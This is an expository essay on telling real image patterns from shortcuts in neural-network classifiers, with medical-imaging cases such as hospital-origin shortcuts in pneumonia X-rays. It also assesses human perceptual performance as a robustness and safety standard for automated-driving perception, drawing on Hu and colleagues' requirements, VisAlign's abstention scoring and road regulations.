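Buckner argues that it would be too hasty to dismiss a pattern as an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds have an additional type of colour receptor, and plumage that looks dull to people may look striking to them. Scientific instruments and programs might also detect real patterns that human senses never evolved to detect. He suggests that networks that predict how proteins fold may use such patterns, spread across the whole molecule and too complicated for people to grasp.

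Whether a pattern counts as an artefact also depends on what someone wants to know. A lens flare is a nuisance to an astronomer measuring a faint star, but a film director may add one on purpose. People's inability to see a pattern therefore does not determine its value, and neither does its success at prediction, since the migraine aura was also a perfect predictor.

The argument is sound, but Buckner equates "non-robust" with "incomprehensible to humans". Ilyas and colleagues define robustness only by whether a small change can reverse a pattern, so a pattern people can see may be non-robust and one they cannot see may be very robust. Buckner also writes that there is usually no true answer about what an adversarial example depicts. That is right for meaningless generated patterns, but an altered photograph of a dog does have a true answer, because the original photograph was taken of a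 real dog.

### Has the classifier changed the subject?

A critic of Buckner might say that people decide what "cat" means. If a network answers "cat" because of a faint texture, it is classifying textures, no matter how often its answers match ours. The critic is right about drawings, where people define the category.

For animals, the argument confuses what a word means with how people find out whether it applies. A laboratory can correctly identify a cat from its DNA, which nobody can see by looking at the animal. People chose the category "cat", but biology determines which animals belong to it.

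A network that relies on a pattern people cannot see is wrong when the pattern doesn't match the object's true category. If someone adds a faint "frog" pattern to a photograph of a dog, an ordinary network classifies it as a frog, though a DNA test would show that the animal is a dog. The network is wrong about this picture, even if the pattern helps it classify thousands of others. To judge whether the pattern is worth using, we need to know how often such mismatches occur where the classifier will be used.

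CIFAR-10 is not much help in answering this question, because its labels come from people looking at the same kind of picture. A fairer test needs outcomes recorded in another way. Medical records contain many such outcomes, as well as good examples of patterns that failed.

### What networks find in medical scans

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to labels based on radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, but only 1.2% of the NIH images did. A network trained on both sets had an AUC (the chance of ranking an image with pneumonia above one without it) of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from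 Indiana University.

The team found that a network could tell which of the two hospital systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Most patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most without it came from NIH, so a program could get a good score, an AUC of 0.861, by ranking Mount Sinai images higher without examining the lungs at all.

The researchers then changed the mix of training images. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the original hospitals. When one had ten times the rate of the other, performance improved at the original hospitals but not in Indiana. The signs of which hospital an image came from were a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the collected data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere.

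Networks can also detect information that experts miss. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On image sets that included data from other hospitals, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Clinical experts often could not identify race from the images at all. Possible explanations such as body-mass index (AUC 0.55) and breast density (0.61) predicted race far less well on their own.

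The networks could still recognise race after the researchers cropped the scans, added noise or filtered out much of the detail. Experts overlook this pattern even though it is hard to remove, so anyone who had inferred from their opinion that the scans contain no information about race would have been mistaken.

A network that can detect race in medical images may misuse that information when diagnosing disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) confirmed that disease classifiers use demographic information as a shortcut. Models that encoded less of this information were often the fairest when tested in new settings. Part of the racial signal may come from how staff take and process the images. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) found that such technical factors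 influence a network's predictions of race.

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 by visible damage, but Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues used patients' reports of pain as the ground truth instead of doctors' readings. They trained a network to predict reported pain directly from the X-ray, using about 25,000 images from 2,877 people, and tested it on 1,295 others.

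The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Among all patients, the network explained only about 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades. Pierson and colleagues conclude that much of the unexplained pain comes from something inside the knee that the standard grade leaves out. If they are right, scoring the network against radiologists' grades would have counted its most valuable predictions as errors.

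Gichoya's results suggest that a network could also recognise race from a knee X-ray and predict more pain for Black patients without finding any additional damage. Its predictions would then account for some of the racial difference automatically. *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (Hill, Koback and Schilling, 2024) shows how easily this type of mistake can happen. The team trained networks on knee X-rays from the same study that Pierson and colleagues used, to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. A knee X-ray doesn't show what someone eats or drinks, and the team traced the predictions to other information in the images that happened to be related to diet.

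Comparing a patient's two knees would help to separate the explanations, because race and diet are the same for both knees and the X-rays usually come from the same clinic. If the network gives a higher score to the knee that hurts more, its prediction must depend on something that differs between the knees.

### Telling a useful pattern from a shortcut

These cases suggest four tests. A developer should first compare the network with an outcome recorded without looking at the image, such as reported pain, a laboratory result or later illness. The beer example shows that this test isn't sufficient, because patients' answers about their diet didn't come from the X-rays either.

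The next test is to vary the site and equipment. If a pattern only reveals the hospital, it adds nothing once we know which hospital the image came from:

P(disease | pattern, hospital) = P(disease | hospital).

The program that recognises only the hospital has an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images but 0.5 within either hospital, which is no better than guessing. A developer can therefore detect this shortcut by scoring the network on each hospital's images separately, and should also test it at hospitals that contributed no training images.

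Some shortcuts still work when a network is tested at a different hospital. Staff often use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to move, so signs of a portable machine may predict serious disease almost everywhere. Buckner suggests checking whether a pattern appears under many different training methods, much as Li and colleagues did. This check provides useful evidence, but networks might rely on signs of the portable machine whichever method is used to train them, and the work on superposition shows that similarly trained networks can share the same artefacts.

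A causal test, which Buckner also recommends, is more informative. Researchers can change the suspected shortcut and keep the patient the same, for example by replacing one machine's marks with another's. If the network's score changes, it depended on the machine. They can also treat the condition and check whether the score falls as the patient recovers. For the knee network, the decisive experiment would be a trial of whether treatment helps patients with high scores but low grades from radiologists.

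Resistance to tampering is a separate requirement. Non-robust features fail it by definition, since a small change to the input can reverse them, but this doesn't make them false. A patient can fake a fever by holding the thermometer against a radiator, but a doctor can still rely on the reading when nobody has a reason to cheat. A scanner that screens aircraft baggage needs much more resistance to tampering than a classifier that sorts a museum's photographs. In medicine, somebody may have a motive to tamper if payment depends on the diagnosis.

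On the published evidence, the pneumonia network failed the test at a new hospital. The race networks passed it, but this supports using them only to identify race, not to diagnose disease. The knee network was compared with an independently recorded outcome, but predicting pain doesn't prove that it found the cause. The patterns in CIFAR-10 also hold in a test set that other researchers collected later, where the two second networks scored 44% and 55%. These patterns have no resistance to tampering, and nobody has compared them with an outcome other than human labels.

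### People record the outcomes too

Critics can object that an independently recorded outcome is just another human judgement. Somebody wrote the pain questionnaire, patients interpret its scale differently, and hospitals decide which racial categories a form offers. Replacing radiologists' grades with reported pain might only exchange one group's opinions for another's.

The objection is serious, because a carefully recorded outcome can be the wrong one to use. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that selected patients for additional care. The program predicted future medical costs as a substitute for illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing this disparity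 would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The cost data were accurate and did not depend on anyone's interpretation of a scan, but they were a poor measure of who needed care.

Even imperfect outcome data can correct human judgement if they don't repeat the same errors. Suppose 100 patients have a tumour, and radiologists see 80 of them. Network A finds the same 80, while network B finds all 100. If the radiologists' readings are the ground truth, both networks find every recorded tumour, and B also seems to raise 20 false alarms. Suppose later medical records include 90 of the 100 tumours and omit the other 10 for reasons unrelated to how visible they were. On average, A finds 72 of the 90 recorded tumours, or 80%, and B finds all 90, so the incomplete records still correctly show that B detects more.

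This advantage disappears if doctors follow up only suspicious scans, because the records will leave out the same 20 tumours. Reported pain could have a milder version of this problem, because patients who hear that their X-ray looks bad may describe their pain differently.

Developers should therefore ask how each outcome came to be recorded and, where possible, use several outcomes whose errors are likely to differ. For a network that scores knees, these could be reported pain, a timed walk and the change in pain after treatment. A patient may exaggerate on a questionnaire, and a bad hip may slow their walk, but neither would explain why the network's score also predicts who improves after a knee operation.

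## Can human performance serve as a safety requirement?

Engineers need a testable requirement before they approve a classifier for use in a car. The requirement must cover more than accuracy on clear photographs, because cars also drive in frost, glare and poor light. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) uses human performance to decide how much image degradation a classifier must withstand. Changes to an image that don't affect what people recognise shouldn't affect what the classifier recognises either.

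### Measuring what people tolerate

The method needs a measure of how much an image has changed for a viewer. The setting on an editing tool is a poor measure, because the same increase in brightness makes a dark photograph easier to read and a bright one harder. Hu and colleagues instead use visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information remains in the altered copy. A VIF of 1 means that the copy is as good as the original, and a higher value means that it is better. For an original x and a copy x′, the visual change is

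Δᵥ(x, x′) = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

In their printed examples, a change of brightness scores 0.507 and a heavy blur scores 0.985.

The human-tolerated range is the amount of degradation up to which people's recognition does not measurably fall. Hu and colleagues define two requirements for images within it:

- Correctness-preservation: the classifier must be at least as accurate on the altered images as on the originals.
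- Prediction-preservation: the classifier must keep its original answer at least as often across the whole range as it does for the slightest changes. Checking this requires no labels.

A classifier can meet the requirement to preserve correctness but fail the requirement to preserve its predictions. In a small illustration with three photographs and six altered copies, a network classified a third of the images correctly both before and after the change. But it kept its answer on only five of the six copies, compared with all three of the least altered ones.

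A changed answer may also be an improvement. Hu, Salay and colleagues added invisible noise to a street scene in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, a position paper from two years earlier. An object detector then mistook a sign for a traffic light, but it also found a car it had missed. A rule that only compares answers would count both changes as failures.

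To find the limits of the range, the 2022 study recruited about 2,000 online participants. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and participants chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers used eight alterations linked to real risks in a checklist of computer-vision hazards, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each alteration. Five people judged each image. The range ends at the first level of visual change where people did significantly worse than on the originals.

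| Alteration (ImageNet photographs) | Limit for correctness | Limit for predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour shift | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Most of these limits are high, probably because the question was easy. Someone who can tell that a blurred shape is a car may not be able to tell which way it is facing. People tolerated twice as much visual change from blur as from colour jitter, so equal visual change doesn't mean equal difficulty, and each alteration needs its own experiment. Each kind of image does too, since the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The limits were more stable within ImageNet, where random subsets of 60% of the images gave similar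 curves.

### What does it take to pass?

Hu and colleagues work through the check for ResNet50 and Gaussian noise. The network was right about 99.53% of the original images and 99.08% of the noisy ones, a shortfall of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass with 95% confidence, the upper end of the plausible range for the shortfall must be zero or less:

0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145.

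This upper end is above zero, so the test has not shown that ResNet50 meets the requirement. Hu and colleagues conclude that it "does not satisfy" the requirement, but the calculation doesn't support that either. The lower end is 0.0045 − 0.0100 = −0.0055, so the network might even be half a point better on noisy images. A larger test could settle the question either way.

The method holds the network to a stricter standard than people. It counts people as tolerating a change unless their performance falls significantly, but counts the network as tolerating it only if tests show that its performance did not fall. ResNet50's shortfall is only 0.74 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 23% of the time. Under the rule applied to people, ResNet50 would therefore also count as tolerating the noise.

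Under the network's rule, even a classifier whose accuracy did not fall would fail the check 95% of the time. To pass reliably, it would have to do better on degraded images than on clear ones. This helps explain why none of the 13 networks in the study passed. But some of the shortfalls were clearly real. One CIFAR-10 network's accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

Medical researchers solve a similar problem in trials that compare a new drug with an established one. They state in advance how large a loss they would accept, then check that the upper end of the plausible range for the loss stays below that limit. If the acceptable loss were 2 percentage points, ResNet50 would pass the noise check, and if it were 1 point, the result would be undecided. An experiment on human vision can't determine the acceptable loss, because someone has to justify it by the harm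 the extra errors would do.

The size of the human study also affects the requirement, and a smaller study can make it stricter. Suppose people are right about 95% of the original images but only 90% of the images at some level of frost. With 100 judgements at that level, the drop is statistically significant and the range ends there. With 40 judgements, it is not significant, so the range continues and the classifier has to handle more frost.

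Both requirements compare a classifier with itself, so a classifier that is consistently wrong can meet them, just as it can pass the safety checks by Huang and colleagues. For example, a program that answers "not car" to every image would meet both. The requirements therefore also need a minimum for performance on clear images, with missed cars and false alarms counted separately.

### Have newer models caught up?

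Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced the single limit with a whole curve. They collected answers from 7,718 participants, who sorted images with 14 kinds of alteration into 16 categories. If sₕ(v) is human accuracy at visual change v, and sₘ(v) is the network's, they calculate two indices:

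human-relative index = 1 − ∫ max(0, sₕ − sₘ) dv / ∫ sₕ dv

superiority index = ∫ max(0, sₘ − sₕ) dv / ∫ sₘ dv

The human-relative index is 1 if the network is never worse than people, and the superiority index is above 0 if it is better anywhere. If people are 90% accurate over the first four-fifths of the range and 50% accurate over the rest, and a network is 80% accurate throughout, their averages look almost equal, at 82% and 80%. The human-relative index is 1 − 0.08/0.82 = 0.90 and the superiority index is 0.06/0.80 = 0.075. The network does worse on images that people find easy and better on images they can hardly read, but the improvement does not make up for missing a pedestrian whom any driver would have seen.

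None of the 21 networks matched human accuracy over the full range. The best three overtook people under Gaussian noise once visual change exceeded 0.85. The largest remaining gaps were for blur. People coped about equally well with four kinds of noise, while most networks handled uniform noise better than Gaussian noise. Researchers can therefore reuse human results for similar kinds of noise, but must test the network on each kind.

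A year later, *LAION-C* reached a more favourable result for machines. It compared 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with human observers, and found that the best models now match or outperform the best people. *LAION-C* argues that blur and noise no longer test how models handle unfamiliar images, because models trained on pictures from the web have already seen many blurred and noisy ones. It uses six strange new distortions instead, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles that are themselves pictures.

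The two studies used different models, distortions and viewing times, so they don't contradict each other. The gap that Shen and colleagues measured probably overstates how far today's best models lag behind people. But *LAION-C* uses artificial distortions that no car will meet, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a model can handle frost on a windscreen. Few published studies seem to have tested the multimodal models of 2025 and 2026 against Hu and colleagues' requirements.

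Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, address which conditions the requirements should cover. They point out that writing a requirement for every possible fault in a camera image is unmanageable and still leaves gaps. They propose combining a list of the things that degrade camera images with an analysis of the situations the vehicle will meet, so that engineers can see which combinations they have missed. This could supply the list of conditions to which a human-based limit applies.

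A limit is also useful on the road only if something detects when conditions exceed it, and a human supervisor may not do this well. In *DistortBench* (2026), three annotators were asked to name the distortion in each of 256 images. Their majority vote was right for all 7 images with Gaussian blur but only 6 of the 16 with white noise. Recognising an object and recognising what is wrong with the picture may therefore be separate skills, though these counts are small.

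### When the right response is to abstain

A classifier that knows ten animals will sooner or later receive a picture of a lorry. Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *VisAlign* (2023), built a test for this out of ten kinds of mammal, including humans. The public version has 900 images in three groups:

- Must-Act (300 images): clear photographs of the ten mammals, some with odd backgrounds or adversarial alterations.
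- Must-Abstain (400 images): other objects, invented creatures that mix two animals, close relatives such as donkeys, and drawings or sculptures of the ten mammals.
- Uncertain (200 images): cropped or degraded photographs.

For each Uncertain image, 134 online workers chose one of the mammals or a single option that covered "none of them", "uncertain" and "unrecognizable". If more than half chose the original animal, the image counts as Must-Act for scoring. Otherwise, it counts as Must-Abstain.

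The team chose a sample of 134 people to estimate each share to within 5 percentage points. The number needed is about 4p(1 − p)/0.05² + 1, where p is the true share, which they assumed was 1/11. For an image on which people split evenly, the same precision requires 401 people, and a sample of 134 gives a margin of nearly 9 points. The estimate is therefore least certain for evenly split images, where it determines whether the system should answer.

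A system earns 1 point for a correct answer on a Must-Act image or for abstaining on a Must-Abstain image. Needlessly abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs c points. On a Must-Act image, a system that is right with probability p gains by answering only if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 450, it has to be more than 99.8% sure.

The team tested five network designs with eight methods of deciding when to abstain. At c = 450, every combination had a negative score. The best scored −115,124, which is 526 points minus a 450-point penalty for each of 257 wrong answers. Pretraining on ImageNet helped, and the best combination then gave 66 wrong answers. A program that abstained every time would have scored at least 400, more than any of these combinations.

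That result is reasonable for a system that can pass hard cases to a person, but a moving car can't abstain in this way. If it can't identify what is ahead, it still has to brake, swerve or carry on, and each of these can cause a crash. The score also gives the same penalty for mistaking a person for a gorilla as for mistaking a camel for a giraffe.

Lee and colleagues report that models whose answers were closer to people's also had better reliability scores, and suggest using this closeness as a stand-in for reliability. The correlation is weak support for this, because the same human judgements determine both scores. An independent measure, such as whether the models' choices led to accidents, would be a better test.

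Their scoring also discourages a system from recognising more than people do. If a photograph of an elephant is so dark that most people cannot recognise it, naming the elephant earns 0 points and abstaining earns 1. Lee and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a sufficiently degraded image contains only noise, so any answer is a guess. They compare their test to the early phase of a drug trial, which checks safety before benefit. Their defence works for a completely black image but is less convincing for one that 40% of people recognise, since that image clearly still contains something to recognise.

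### People miss things too

*The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) showed how much experts can overlook. The researchers asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

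The gorilla was easy to see for anyone looking for it. If participants in an experiment like Hu and colleagues' were asked whether each image contains a gorilla, it would fall well within the human-tolerated range. Such experiments measure what people can recognise when told what to look for, but at work people also have to notice things nobody has mentioned. A requirement based on prompted recognition therefore sets a higher standard than one based on people's performance at work, and it's the better choice for safety. It still inherits any mistakes people make even when prompted.

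Comparing a system with people at work makes more sense when the system assists them. *Toolbox Spotter* (2021), which describes a system that detects people near heavy machinery, argues for judging the system by how much it improves the awareness of workers, who get tired and distracted, rather than only by whether its detection rate exceeds a fixed threshold. As with luggage screening, the system helps less if it tends to miss the same people that the worker misses. It also helps less if the worker looks around less because they rely on it.

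### Equal error rates, unequal harm

Two observers can make equally many mistakes and do very different amounts of damage. The expected harm is

Σ (how often a situation occurs) × (chance of an error in it) × (harm that the error does),

summed over situations and kinds of error. A human-tolerated range affects only the middle term. Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, give the example of a car that mistakes a distant pedestrian for a cyclist. It may do exactly what it would have done anyway. The costs that some researchers derive from annotators' disagreement don't capture this either, because they measure how clear an image is.

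The qualities of a good detector also depend on the task, so one human error rate can't serve as the standard for both emergency braking and high-speed lane keeping. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) measures how far away a system can reliably detect an object at a required level of confidence. The paper recommends accepting low-confidence detections for emergency braking, because finding a pedestrian early matters more than avoiding false alarms. It recommends a higher confidence requirement for lane keeping at high speed, where a false detection could destabilise the car.

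Timing matters as well. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses an automated car approaching a stopped one. Its tracking software remembers the stopped car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. Consider two invented detectors:

| | Share of frames missed | Pattern of misses | Chance of 14 misses in a row |
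|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10% | Independent from frame to frame | 1 in 100 trillion |
| Detector B | 0.1% | Every frame of one stopped car in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Detector B makes a hundredth as many errors as Detector A but is far more dangerous. Hu and colleagues' test scores single images and averages the results, so it would not reveal the greater danger.

Errors can also repeat across vehicles. If 1,000 human drivers pass a newly designed warning sign each day, and each has an independent 1% chance of misreading it, about ten will misread it on a typical day, and more than twenty only rarely. If every car instead runs the same software, and that software cannot read 1% of new designs, the average across new designs is still ten misreadings a day, but they all come from the 1% of designs that all 1,000 cars misread.

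People share some weaknesses too, since low sun dazzles every driver on the road. One advantage of a shared software fault is that the manufacturer can correct it in every car at once. A safety case should still cover the worst plausible day as well as the average one, and human error rates for single images don't measure how bad that day could be.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest a way to make some of these errors harmless. The classifier returns the smallest set of categories whose combined probability reaches a chosen level, instead of a single answer. If it gives 55% to "cyclist", 40% to "pedestrian" and 5% to "car", the set for 95% is cyclist and pedestrian, and the vehicle chooses an action that is safe for both. This works if the probabilities are accurate and such an action exists. In dense traffic there may be none, because braking hard for a possible pedestrian could cause a collision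 from behind.

### Other sensors can make up the difference

A system may be safe even if its camera doesn't match human vision. Radar can measure the distance to a vehicle through fog that hides it from both people and cameras, and a thermal camera can detect a pedestrian on an unlit road. An extra sensor helps less in conditions such as heavy rain, which can degrade both the camera and the radar.

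More sensors also bring new kinds of error. Salay and Czarnecki mention exhaust fumes on a cold day, which a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) may register as a solid object. A camera image quickly resolves the confusion. Engineers therefore have to test the sensors together. If a camera alone falls short of the human-tolerated range, they should check whether another sensor covers the gap in the same weather and for the same objects. The shortfall is a reason to reject the system only if no other sensor does.

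### The case for a human minimum

Supporters of human-based requirements can accept most of these objections. Salay and Czarnecki observe that society already treats the eyesight of a mature, unimpaired person as good enough for driving, so an automated system should reach at least that level and may exceed it. They don't want it to copy human weaknesses, so they would compare its decisions with people's only where people are right. They would also compare results separately for easy and difficult images, because an overall average can hide failures on images that any person would recognise.

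Treating human performance as a minimum requirement is a good answer to the objection that radiologists can miss a gorilla in a scan. A minimum does not excuse a machine for missing what radiologists miss, because other requirements can demand more. Engineers can also test against human performance now, whereas a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like may never exist. Hu and colleagues (2020) claimed only that human performance can be used to specify part of the minimum that people should expect from a system. They also noted that tests can reveal a violation but cannot prove that a requirement is met.

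The defence is weaker against objections about harm and shared failures. A system can equal or beat people on every category of image and still miss the same stopped car 14 times in a row. The "minimum" also depends on which people are tested and under what conditions. Hu and colleagues' participants saw a still picture for a fifth of a second, while a driver watches a moving scene, often for several seconds. A driver could probably recognise cars through more frost than those participants did. If so, the published limits are too lenient for a car.

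### What road rules compare with a human

Regulators also use a human benchmark, mainly for driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, refers to a "competent and careful" human driver, and its guidance describes how such a driver responds when another car cuts in. Once the other car drifts further than normal, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. The automated system should avoid any collision that this driver could have avoided.

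This model represents perception only as a delay. It assumes the driver always sees the other car, even though frost or glare could hide it. A manufacturer could therefore pass the cut-in scenarios on a clear test track without showing that its cameras match human vision in bad weather. Other parts of the regulation set sensing requirements, such as detection range, directly rather than by comparison with human vision.

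Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has a similar benchmark. Its safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver. If one driver in ten is careless and crashes ten times as often as the rest, the average crash rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times that of a careful driver. A system with 40% fewer crashes than average would still crash 1.14 times as often as a careful driver.

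ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in 2024, deals more directly with AI components in road vehicles. In the process it describes, developers derive a component's requirements from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle, then collect evidence that the component meets them. It doesn't use human eyesight as the pass criterion. A developer could include Hu and colleagues' limits in that evidence, but would have to explain how those limits relate to the particular vehicle's hazards.

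The requirement for the camera can be very different if it is derived from what the vehicle needs. At 60 km/h, the driver in the UN model needs 37.5 metres to stop, 19.2 before braking and 18.3 while braking, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. An automated car that reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard needs 26.6 metres. Its camera could recognise a stationary obstacle when it is about 11 metres closer than the driver would have to, and the car would still stop in time.
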